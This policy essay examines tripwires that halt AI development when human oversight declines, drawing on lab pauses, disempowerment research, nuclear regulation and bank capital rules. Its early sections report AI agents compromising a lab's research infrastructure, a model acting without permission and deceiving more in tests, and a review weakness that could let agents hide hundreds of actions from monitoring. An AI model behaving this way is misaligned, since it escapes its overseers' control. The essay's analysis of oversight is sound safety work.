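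| July–August | Shut down a service used for training on 20 July, restored it with restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks | It had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an incident that also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 7 August | Confined Astra to more secure environments | Preliminary evidence that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability |
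| September | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error |
| September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests showed more deception and more actions taken without permission than in the previous model |

Incidents prompted both training pauses. The August restrictions followed a threshold set in advance, but that threshold measured what Astra could do, not how well people oversaw it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a response to a measured decline. But when each model is compared with its predecessor, the baseline moves, so a series of models that were each slightly worse than the last might pass.

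An incident is hard to dispute as a trigger, but it comes late. OpenAI took the July action after its agents had already compromised its systems, and a more capable model might have left less time to react. Still, the pauses show that a laboratory can stop valuable work for weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the September pause hurt it competitively.

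The company also decided when to resume. Before 1 October it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. The laboratory's lifting conditions for tier 3 require such outside verification before work resumes.

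### When restricted work moves elsewhere

In the week after the 7 August restrictions, OpenAI's allocation of computing power to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

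The data cover only one week of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says only that they are consistent with substitution. Researchers also told the company that they had found other uses for the computing power. Moving work to weaker models reduced the danger if the danger was Astra's hacking ability, but the restriction would have achieved very little if the aim had been to slow AI research as a whole.

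An oversight tripwire could make matters worse if the work it stops moves elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has two divisions that each make 500 AI-written changes a quarter. People review and can explain 40% of the changes in the first division and 60% in the second, or 50% overall. Tier 3 stops the first division's work. If 85% of its agents' output moves to the second division, that division makes 925 changes a quarter, but its reviewers can handle only 300. The reviewed share falls to 32%. If the first division's reviewers move too, they can handle another 200 changes, and the share is 54%.

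The laboratory should therefore decide where agents and reviewers go before it stops anything. It could cap the number of AI-written changes across all divisions, or let agents move only when reviewers move with them. It should also keep measuring the share for the whole laboratory.

### Rules for several laboratories at once

Much of the pressure to abandon a tripwire comes from competitors. 80,000 Hours points out that every week a company holds back gives rivals time to attract its customers, investors and researchers. It also reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rule that binds all the leading laboratories would remove much of this pressure.

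In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he suggested checkpoints at which a developer whose model reached a defined capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. The threshold would be the tripwire, and the action would be to hold the model back until the developer had that evidence. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common standards, with limited exemptions from competition law if necessary, and that governments seek a wider agreement, particularly with China.

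In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposed principles for legislation and some voluntary steps. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. It said it would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory.

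A fixed wait doesn't require anyone to detect a decline or interpret a reading, but it ends on schedule, whatever people have learned in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for illustration, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. The January delay is more like a gate, although Anthropic decides for itself whether its progress is good enough.

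According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lifland and co-authors proposed in 2026 to cap the computing power that developers may use for capabilities research and to require a delay before developers may use a new model in AI research. A cap on the total addresses the substitution in OpenAI's data, because moving work between models wouldn't free any of the allowance. But the cap would require people to separate capabilities research from safety research, and companies would have a reason to classify ambiguous projects as safety work. Most of the computing power that OpenAI gave Astra between 20 July and 6 August was for testing safety and security improvements, which shows how closely the two kinds of research can be connected.

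None of these proposals uses a measure of human oversight as its trigger. Laboratories could agree on a common minimum for the share of changes that are reviewed, but they would need the same definitions of a change, a review and an adequate explanation. They would also need outsiders to check the figures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised access for embedded evaluators, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that they have not yet provided the employee-like access they promised, and that audits will achieve little unless a bad result has consequences.

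### What the law requires

Anthropic describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice as starting to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. As described, these requirements let each developer choose the indicators, the levels and most of the actions in its framework, so they would not themselves oblige a developer to act if human review declined.

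OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the California law and the EU AI Act in mind, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases models used internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight mechanisms. But oversight can also decline without being circumvented.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses understanding but doesn't specify how much is enough. Bodkin and colleagues also looked at banking, where US regulators expect firms to validate their models and record problems. The 2026 revision of the regulators' guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

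If a law holds a company to the framework it has published, the invented laboratory could give its three tiers legal force by writing them into that framework. But it would then have a reason to publish levels it was unlikely to reach. Thezvi notes that Anthropic already maintains a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies will submit one document for the law and use another for their real decisions. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting the minimum level itself, or by asking the laboratory to show how it calculated its own.

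## Triggers for loss of human influence across society

A regulator can set a minimum share of changes that must be reviewed at a laboratory because someone there counts the changes and someone can stop them, but nobody has either role for a whole economy.

Suppose a government wanted a tripwire on labour's share of national income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60% in the United States for more than a century. In this invented case, the floor is 50%, the share falls by 1 point a year and the measurement error is 1 point. The response time is four years: one for statisticians to publish and revise the figure, two for legislators to pass a law, and one for the law to take effect. The formula for the reviewed share then gives:

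trigger level = 50 + (1 × 4) + 1 = 55%

If the share fell by 3 points a year instead, the tripwire would have to be set at 63%. Because the historical share is 60%, the tripwire would fire before any decline.

The 50% floor for labour share is also harder to defend than the laboratory's floor. The laboratory can plant bugs and measure how many its engineers find at different levels of review, but no comparable experiment can show whether a government would still listen to its citizens at a labour share of 45%. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. The share could also fall for reasons other than AI, such as rising rents or factories moving abroad. Even if everyone agreed on the cause, a finance ministry, a competition authority and a parliament could each think another body was responsible for responding.

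### The proposed metrics and who could act on them

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for the economy, culture and politics. The middle column of this table is a rough guide to what people measure now.

| Proposed metric | Measurement now | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Official statistics, with a delay | Legislators, through taxes and transfers |
| AI's share of GDP | No separate category in standard national accounts | Legislators, once statisticians agree on a definition |
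| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | No standard count, though a company could survey its own | Company boards and financial regulators |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | No standard count, though banks could flag some of it | Financial regulators, through spending limits |
| Share of popular content made by AI | Estimates that rely on fallible detection software | Platforms and media regulators |
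| Relationships between people and AI | Surveys and AI companies' own records | AI companies and consumer regulators |
| Complexity of legislation | Word counts are easy, but comprehensibility is hard to measure | Parliaments |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Scattered disclosures | Governments, which would be policing themselves |

AI's share of GDP could fall even as AI took over more work. If the price of AI services dropped by 90% and companies used five times as much, their spending on AI would halve. Unsupervised spending is probably a better trigger, because a bank can check whether a person approved a payment, and a regulator can cap the payments that nobody approved. The total wouldn't start at zero, since trading algorithms already spend money without human approval.

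The complexity of legislation is a flawed trigger because laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI. An AI system that explains a statute in plain language may also leave citizens better informed than they were when the statute was shorter.

### Why adoption alone cannot carry a trigger

Most of these figures rise as people use more AI, whether that use increases their influence or reduces it. One programmer might have AI write all her code and build things she could never have built alone, while another approves code he doesn't understand because his employer expects him to keep up. An adoption statistic counts each of them as one user. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish helping people from displacing their influence.

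Suppose AI drafts 90% of decisions in each of two benefits offices. When inspectors plant errors in the drafts, officials correct eight in ten in the first office and one in ten in the second. A trigger based on AI adoption would treat the offices alike, whereas one based on the share of planted errors corrected would fire only in the second, where officials have largely stopped exercising judgement.

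Formal definitions of power have related problems. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several. One, called POWER, is the value a person could expect to obtain from a situation, averaged over the goals she might have. A citizen who receives a generous payment whatever she does scores highly, even though she controls nothing. Another, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next, but not whether she can get anything she wants.

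AI that helps its user can also reduce other people's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an assistant that does this to a bystander, who may still end up with a good outcome, but no longer through her own actions. For example, if AI lets a company's lobbyists send a ministry ten times as many submissions, a letter from one citizen carries less weight. A national average could show a gain in influence even if most people had lost some.

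### Measuring disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment more directly in *Who's in Charge?* by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when the paper appeared, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS may be just as able to live as she wants.

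A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort beliefs, judgements or actions. An AI model rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, "moderate" means the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions, and "severe" means the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

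Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe risks, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. They think these last two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

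Anthropic can track this indicator and respond to it, because it holds the records and can change the model. Sampling error is small enough that a repeat of the study would distinguish a 10% change in the rate of severe belief distortion from chance. Rating errors matter more. Over 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a single level separates moderate from severe. If the AI rater wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two thirds of the measured figure. A new rating model could therefore cause a false alarm, as it could with Anthropic's index of AI-led research.

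The trend is harder to interpret than the level. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025, and it rose even within the riskiest topics. But users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have had less reason to rate technical conversations as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause. An alarm on this series would have justified little more than an investigation.

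User satisfaction would give no warning either, because people rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. A company that waited for complaints would miss much of the problem, and training models to win users' approval might make it worse.

Even a perfect measure of these conversations would cover only part of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Citizens could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values in every conversation, yet have no say in how AI-run companies and ministries treat them.

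### The enrichment paradox

As with the laboratory's floor, a wide safety margin matters most if the decline ends in a sudden collapse. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models such a collapse using three main quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1: human capability (*H*), the share of work that people delegate to AI (*D*), and AI capability (*K*).

change in *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

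change in *D* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

In the first equation, people learn from the work they still do, at a rate set by α, and lose skill at the work they delegate, at a rate set by β. The small number ε lets them relearn a skill from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI outperforms them (γ) and when others delegate (δ). Delegation can therefore lead to more delegation, because as people lose skill, AI looks better by comparison.

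Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of AI capability, *K*, and found that more capable AI paradoxically left its users less capable. Average human capability ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 when *K* was 0.90 and 0.05 when *K* was 0.95. They call the point of steepest decline the critical threshold, *K*\*, and put it at about 0.85. They propose watching measures of human skill for two warning signals, larger fluctuations and slower recovery from disturbances.

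The value of 0.85 depends heavily on assumptions. The simulations use chosen values for learning, forgetting and social pressure, and assume that AI can do 70% of cognitive tasks. When Park and colleagues varied these, *K*\* moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92, though they note in their supplement that these ranges come from an earlier set of runs with different baseline values. The result also depends on the starting point, because the equations have two stable outcomes whenever *K* is below 1. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and keep no skill. The simulations began with capability near 0.8 and delegation near 0.1, and a different start could lead to the other outcome at the same level of AI capability.

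*K*\* would also make a fragile trigger. Park and colleagues estimate *K* by dividing AI scores on four tests by human scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. A tripwire at 0.85 would have fired that month, but not with a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result, which reduces the average to 0.83. The simulated time steps have no fixed length in months or years, so the model can't be used to predict how soon a collapse should follow.

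Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The equation fitted well with only three parameters. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay but not the existence of a threshold, and they describe *K*\* as a hypothesis.

The paper's claim about irreversibility needs even more caution. The paper says that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. With the paper's baseline rates, though, the first equation takes at least 130 time steps to reduce capability from 0.5 to 0.01, even if people delegate everything. If people then delegate nothing, capability returns to 0.5 in about 78 steps. The paper gives 77.8 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another for a recovery from zero,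 which takes about 92 steps under the equation.

People in the model become trapped because of its second equation, under which delegation keeps growing as long as AI outperforms them. They recover only if everyone gives up the better tool, so irreversibility is mainly a problem of incentives, as it is for Kulveit and colleagues.

### How reliable early-warning signals are

The warning signals that Park and colleagues propose come from research on tipping points in ecology and climate. A system that is losing stability tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. They often look for it with this equation:

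*y*(next) = φ × *y*(now) + random error

Here *y* is the distance from the system's normal state. If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains at the next reading. As φ rises towards 1, disturbances last longer and the system may be approaching a tipping point. φ measures the same autocorrelation that causes false alarms in a cumulative sum.

According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), the method works only if pressure on the system builds slowly and in a consistent direction, random shocks are small, and researchers have frequent, accurate data. A large shock or a rapid increase in pressure can tip a system without warning. AI adoption may well violate these conditions, since a new model can within months change what companies automate.

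Social statistics are also too sparse. With 40 quarterly readings, an estimate of φ near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14. If φ rose from 0.5 in one decade to 0.7 in the next, the apparent rise would be barely larger than its own standard error, so twenty years of data would not reliably reveal it.

Early warning signals have had mixed results in other fields. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that they failed to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies. It cites earlier work in which the signals were of limited use with real lake data and falsely predicted abrupt sea ice loss. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses three simple systems and finds that the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point, when there may be no time to respond.

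*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) is more encouraging. It looked for slowing down in students' mathematics practice scores, and almost 78% of those with early signals later moved to a markedly different level of performance. But the signals show only that a state is becoming unstable, not what will replace it, so a society reorganising itself for the better could set off the same alarm as one losing control.

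Hindsight can make any of these signals look more reliable than it is. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that researchers can choose measures and thresholds that fit past tipping points but fail on future ones. Du Plessis and colleagues add that researchers must test systems that did not tip, to learn how often a signal appears when no collapse follows.

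Suppose 5% of societies are heading for collapse, and a warning signal appears in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. About five in six alarms would be false. These rates are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones for the loss of human influence to AI, because there are no completed cases to count.

### Acting early or waiting for demonstrated harm

If people can lose influence much faster than they can regain it, a trigger has to fire early, when the evidence is weak. The laboratory's rule was to act once the probability of a miss reached 1 ÷ (1 + *R*), where *R* is how many times worse a miss is than an unnecessary firing. Applied to the invented signal, the rule gives these results:

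| *R* | Act at a probability of | With the signal (17%) | Without the signal (1.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | Wait | Wait |
| 20 | 4.8% | Act | Wait |
| 99 | 1% | Act | Act |

The signal changes the decision only if *R* is between about 5 and 76. Someone who believes the loss would be permanent and catastrophic will choose a much higher *R*, and should then act whether or not the signal appears. That person has reason to support permanent safeguards and does not need a tripwire.

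Within the range where the signal matters, most alarms are false, and each one can lead to lost jobs, reduced services or slower growth. Du Plessis and colleagues note that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility, and cite evidence that people are less likely to cooperate to avoid crossing a threshold when they are uncertain where it lies. Governments probably can't ask voters and rival countries many times to accept a costly restriction because of a 17% chance of danger.

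Delay is risky because the institutions that must respond may be weakening too. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that repeated crises use up the experts and money that governments need for long-term problems, until recovery becomes infeasible. In his simulations, this happens in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and in 25 to 35 years with some of them, but these estimates rest on assumed rates of erosion and are weak evidence about any real government. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly argues that legislators should pass a tax on AI use before governments stop depending on citizens' work and lose their reason to help them.

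Legislators could pass the law in advance and have it take effect when a statistic reaches a set level, as with the extra unemployment benefits in the United States. In the invented labour-share example, this would remove the two years of legislating and lower the trigger level from 55% to 53%. A later parliament could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

There is a serious case for waiting until someone can demonstrate harm. Labour's share of US income stayed near 60% through a century of mechanisation, yet a tripwire based on how many tasks machines had taken over might have fired in every decade of it. A government that sees only a rising φ also has little idea what to fix, but it can correct AI's decisions once it knows they are wrongly refusing benefits. Early restrictions can do damage too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that takes control of culture to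 protect people from AI gains power over those same people. And crossing a threshold is not always final. Du Plessis and colleagues describe systems that return to safety if the pressure reverses quickly enough.

Waiting works only if people notice the harm while they can still reverse it. They may not notice it when incomes are rising and users approve of the conversations that mislead them. Reversing it may also be difficult if people would have to give up a better tool or persuade a government that no longer needs them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it.

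Testing those means directly is easier than inferring them from fluctuations in national statistics. Once a year, a tax office could process a sample of cases without AI and record how long its staff took and how many errors they made. If the sample took one day in the first year and four in the third, the office would have demonstrated a loss of capacity before any taxpayer suffered from it, and its director could require staff to handle some cases unaided. In Park and colleagues' simulations, such practice helps, though the size of the benefit depends on the same assumed parameters. The exercise takes few enough resources that the office could tolerate some false alarms, but it tests only whether officials could run the office without AI, not whether citizens could still influence what the office does.

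## How trigger systems have performed in nuclear safety, banking and conservation

Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and park managers have all tied actions to continuous measures, some of them for decades. Their experience shows how people respond when a reading crosses a threshold and what even carefully designed thresholds can miss.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, after critics called its earlier oversight too subjective. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the new system's first years in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). Under the old system, the NRC rated each reactor about once every two years and could put poor performers on a watch list, but it did little more than observe them. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the old system's last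 ten years on the list, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

### How the NRC set its colour bands

Plants now calculate a set of performance indicators every quarter and report them to the NRC, which checks the figures. Each reading is Green, White, Yellow or Red. One indicator counts unplanned scrams, in which operators or automatic systems suddenly shut down a reactor:

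scram rate = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran in those quarters

The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. A plant with four scrams in 6,000 hours has a rate of 4.7, which is White. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024).

| Band | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Basis for the upper limit |
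|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | About 95% of plants had stayed within it |
| White | Above 3, up to 6 | Beyond it, the yearly risk of core damage rises by more than 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Above 6, up to 25 | Beyond it, that risk rises by more than 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Above 25 | None |

The Green limit is based on what most plants could achieve. For each indicator, the industry supplied every plant's worst recorded value, and NRC staff chose a round number that about 95% of plants had not exceeded. They preferred this to the mean plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants would have raised both the mean and the standard deviation, loosening the limit for every plant.

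The other two limits come from risk models. Analysts raised the scram rate in models of typical plants and calculated how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The NRC concedes that it has no clear numerical definition of unacceptable risk. It took 1 in 100,000 from its guidelines on when a plant may change the terms of its licence. For some indicators, even large changes barely affected the modelled risk, so staff had to set those thresholds another way.

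Past performance is a poor basis for a minimum standard, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) largely limits its use of industry norms to the mildest threshold, which triggers an extra inspection. It bases the more severe thresholds on risk estimates where it can. The NRC also set the norms mostly from 1990s data and did not update them as new data came in, so a gradual decline across the whole industry would not relax them.

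Some of the thresholds have much weaker foundations. One indicator is the percentage of decisions that staff make correctly and on time in emergency drills, such as how to classify the emergency and whom to notify. From old inspection reports, NRC staff inferred 51 failures in 1,410 decisions, a success rate of about 96%. They took the square root of that percentage, given as 9.7, and used it as a standard deviation. They subtracted it from the success rate to get about 87%, then rounded up to set the threshold at 90%.

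The NRC admits that the calculation behind the 90% threshold may not be rigorous, and it isn't. A plant's score covers roughly 120 decisions over two years, so if they were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 points and 90% would be nearly four standard deviations below the average. But a group of specialists from the NRC, the states and industry also judged 90% to be suitably high, and the number is still in use. It works as a convention that people agreed on in advance, and the calculation adds very little.

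A plant could meet the 90% standard by sending the same well-rehearsed team to every drill. The NRC therefore added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill or a real event in the past two years, with a threshold of 80%. A laboratory that tests whether people can explain AI-written code could likewise record how many of its engineers have taken the test, so that it doesn't judge all of them by the results of a few experts.

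Some industry representatives warned that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand if the scram counted against the plant. The NRC tried a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original. A laboratory that counts emergency stops of AI agents faces the same choice. Every stop is a sign that something may have gone wrong, but managers should want an engineer in doubt to stop the agent.

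### What each colour obliges people to do

NRC inspectors rate the problems they find using the same four colours. An *action matrix* then sets the response to the indicators and findings, as summarised here from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the plant does | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything Green, apart from White findings that the plant identified itself | Corrects its own problems | Routine inspections |
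| 2 | Other White results | Analyses the causes | An additional inspection |
| 3 | One Yellow | Also examines whether its safety culture contributed | A broader inspection, and a meeting with senior managers |
| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | Writes an improvement plan and commissions an outside review of its safety culture | The broadest inspection, a letter setting out what the plant must do, and possibly legal orders |
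| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Stops operating | An order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence |

The matrix leaves the NRC more discretion as the problems get worse. A White result leads more or less automatically to an additional inspection. In Column 4, only the letter is mandatory, and officials only have to consider the other legal steps. The agency's executive director must approve any departure from the matrix and inform the commissioners. The invented laboratory could copy this rule by requiring its chief executive to report every exception to the board.

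A plant can't leave a column just by waiting for a better reading. A White indicator counts against it until inspectors have satisfactorily completed the additional inspection. If the indicator returns to Green before then, the NRC replaces it with a White finding. A plant in Column 4 stays there until it has done what the letter requires, even if nothing else still counts against it. These rules keep restrictions from switching on and off as readings move around a threshold, and they make people look for the cause.

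The NRC has revised the document that contains the matrix more than 25 times since 2000. In May 2026 it changed the entry criteria for Columns 2, 3 and 4 and the treatment of White findings that plants identify themselves. Exempting such findings from Column 2 gives plants a reason to look for their own faults, but it may also reduce scrutiny of a plant with a real weakness. A public table lists the date of each revision with a short explanation, so outsiders can see how the criteria have changed.

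### What happened in the first five years

Between 2001 and 2005, plants submitted more than 30,000 indicator reports, and only 156 were outside the acceptable band. Inspectors made over 4,000 findings, about 97% of them Green. Even so, GAO found that 79 of the 103 operating plants received extra oversight at some point, usually one additional inspection. Five plants reached the highest level of oversight at which a reactor may still operate.

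These figures show that the thresholds led to action, but not how many accidents the action prevented, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for a comparison over five years. GAO's main criticism was that the NRC could do better at spotting early signs of decline. Inspectors told GAO that a plant's performance often deteriorated because of complacent managers, human error or an ineffective system for correcting faults. A scram may reveal such weaknesses only after they have caused trouble.

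### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio noticed that one had tipped. Beside it they found a cavity with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for that purpose, was holding back the pressurized coolant.

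The NRC has an indicator for coolant leaks, but it was poorly suited to the one at Davis-Besse. It measures identified leakage as a percentage of the plant's legal limit and turns White above 50%. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains that tests had produced corrosion of about 4 inches a year from leaks far below the usual limit and too small for the plant's detection systems to measure directly. At that rate, acid could get through the steel in about 20 months while the indicator stayed Green. Lowering the threshold to 25% wouldn't have helped, because the dangerous leak might not have registered at all.

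When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first tested its performance indicators on 17 plants, they included Davis-Besse as an example of average performance. The NRC found that the indicators generally separated poor plants from superior ones but were less effective at distinguishing average performance. It also expected a few serious events to occur with little or no warning in the indicators, so it never intended them to replace inspections.

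In this case people had plenty of warning from other sources. Boric acid kept fouling the air coolers and radiation monitor filters inside the containment building. In 1998, acid badly corroded three nuts on a valve, dissolving one completely, and an engineer from the plant later presented the lessons at an industry workshop. During a shutdown in 2000, workers began to clean the acid deposits off the reactor lid, but managers kept to the schedule and had the lid put back before the workers finished. Quality auditors praised the cleaning as thorough without looking at the lid.

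The NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for failing to put together information it already had. The plant, the NRC and the wider industry had all failed to learn from earlier leaks. The plant's engineering staff had also shrunk from 218 people in 1991 to 123 in 2001. The task force didn't study the effects in detail, but it found that the remaining engineers were overstretched. A cumulative-sum chart of engineering staff might have drawn attention to the decline years before anyone found the cavity.

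The regulator had also extended a deadline. It had asked plants at high risk of cracking to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001, and prepared an order to shut down Davis-Besse when the operator wanted to wait until spring. It then received more information and let the plant run until 16 February with extra precautions. The lining held for those weeks, though neither the regulator nor the operator knew the plant depended on it.

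The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The invented laboratory could miss a similar problem if the share of changes it reviewed stayed at 80% while one unreviewed change disabled part of its monitoring. Random audits would give it some chance of finding the change. It should also have someone collect odd observations that no indicator covers, such as logs that keep disappearing, and check whether they share a cause.

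### Banks and the delay in reported capital

US bank regulators once had wide discretion over troubled banks and preferred to deal with them informally. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. GAO judged that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators took such action. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would require prompt and forceful action against specific unsafe practices.

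Congress created *prompt corrective action*, a set of mandatory steps that depend on a bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Congress wanted to correct weaknesses in oversight during the 1980s banking crisis, according to GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007). Congress also told regulators to write safety standards based on criteria other than capital.

The rules sort banks into five categories, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised. By one measure, core capital as a share of assets, a bank is well capitalised at 5% or more, undercapitalised below 4% and significantly undercapitalised below 3%. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan for restoring its capital. Below 3%, regulators must take stronger action, which can include replacing managers. Once tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, falls to 2% of assets, regulators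 must normally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

Closing a bank before its capital reaches zero is meant to limit the cost to the insurance fund, because the bank's assets should still cover its deposits. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that more than 300 insured banks and thrifts failed in the financial crisis that began in 2007, at an estimated cost to the fund of almost $60 billion. According to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, GAO concluded that the capital triggers had done little to save troubled banks or contain the cost, because capital lags behind other signs of a bank's health.

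A hypothetical bank shows how the delay arises. It reports assets of $100 million and debts of $92 million, so its capital is 8% of its assets. Borrowers will never repay $5 million of its loans, but the bank still counts that money as an asset. Its true capital is $3 million, or about 3.2% of its true assets. It should already be under restrictions, but the 8% it reports is well above every threshold. The error term in the formula for a trigger level was based on the assumption that readings were as likely to be too low as too high. A troubled bank's reported capital is more likely to be too high, and so is a reviewed share if engineers decide for themselves what counts as an adequate explanation.

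The number of failures alone doesn't prove that the triggers failed, because they are partly meant to close weak banks. The cost to the fund is better evidence, though a collapse in prices can make a solvent bank insolvent before any regulator can act. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a report from the central bank's inspector general, found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately. It attributed the disappointing results to the sudden, severe economic decline and to the limitations of a framework based on capital, which triggered action too late.

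GAO had found a different failure in 1991, when regulators could see the problem but often responded too weakly. Mandatory steps addressed that weakness but made the choice of indicator more important. GAO's original proposal might have given earlier warning, because a bank can lend recklessly for years before it records a loss. But reckless lending is much harder to define than a capital ratio, and easier for a bank to dispute.

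### The countercyclical buffer

The *countercyclical capital buffer* relies less on fixed steps. When lending grows unusually fast, national authorities require banks to hold extra capital, and in a downturn they lift that requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The main indicator is the *credit-to-GDP gap*, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and its long-term trend.

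The international standard is the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). Its common formula suggests no buffer while the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and a buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. In between, the suggestion rises in a straight line:

suggested buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

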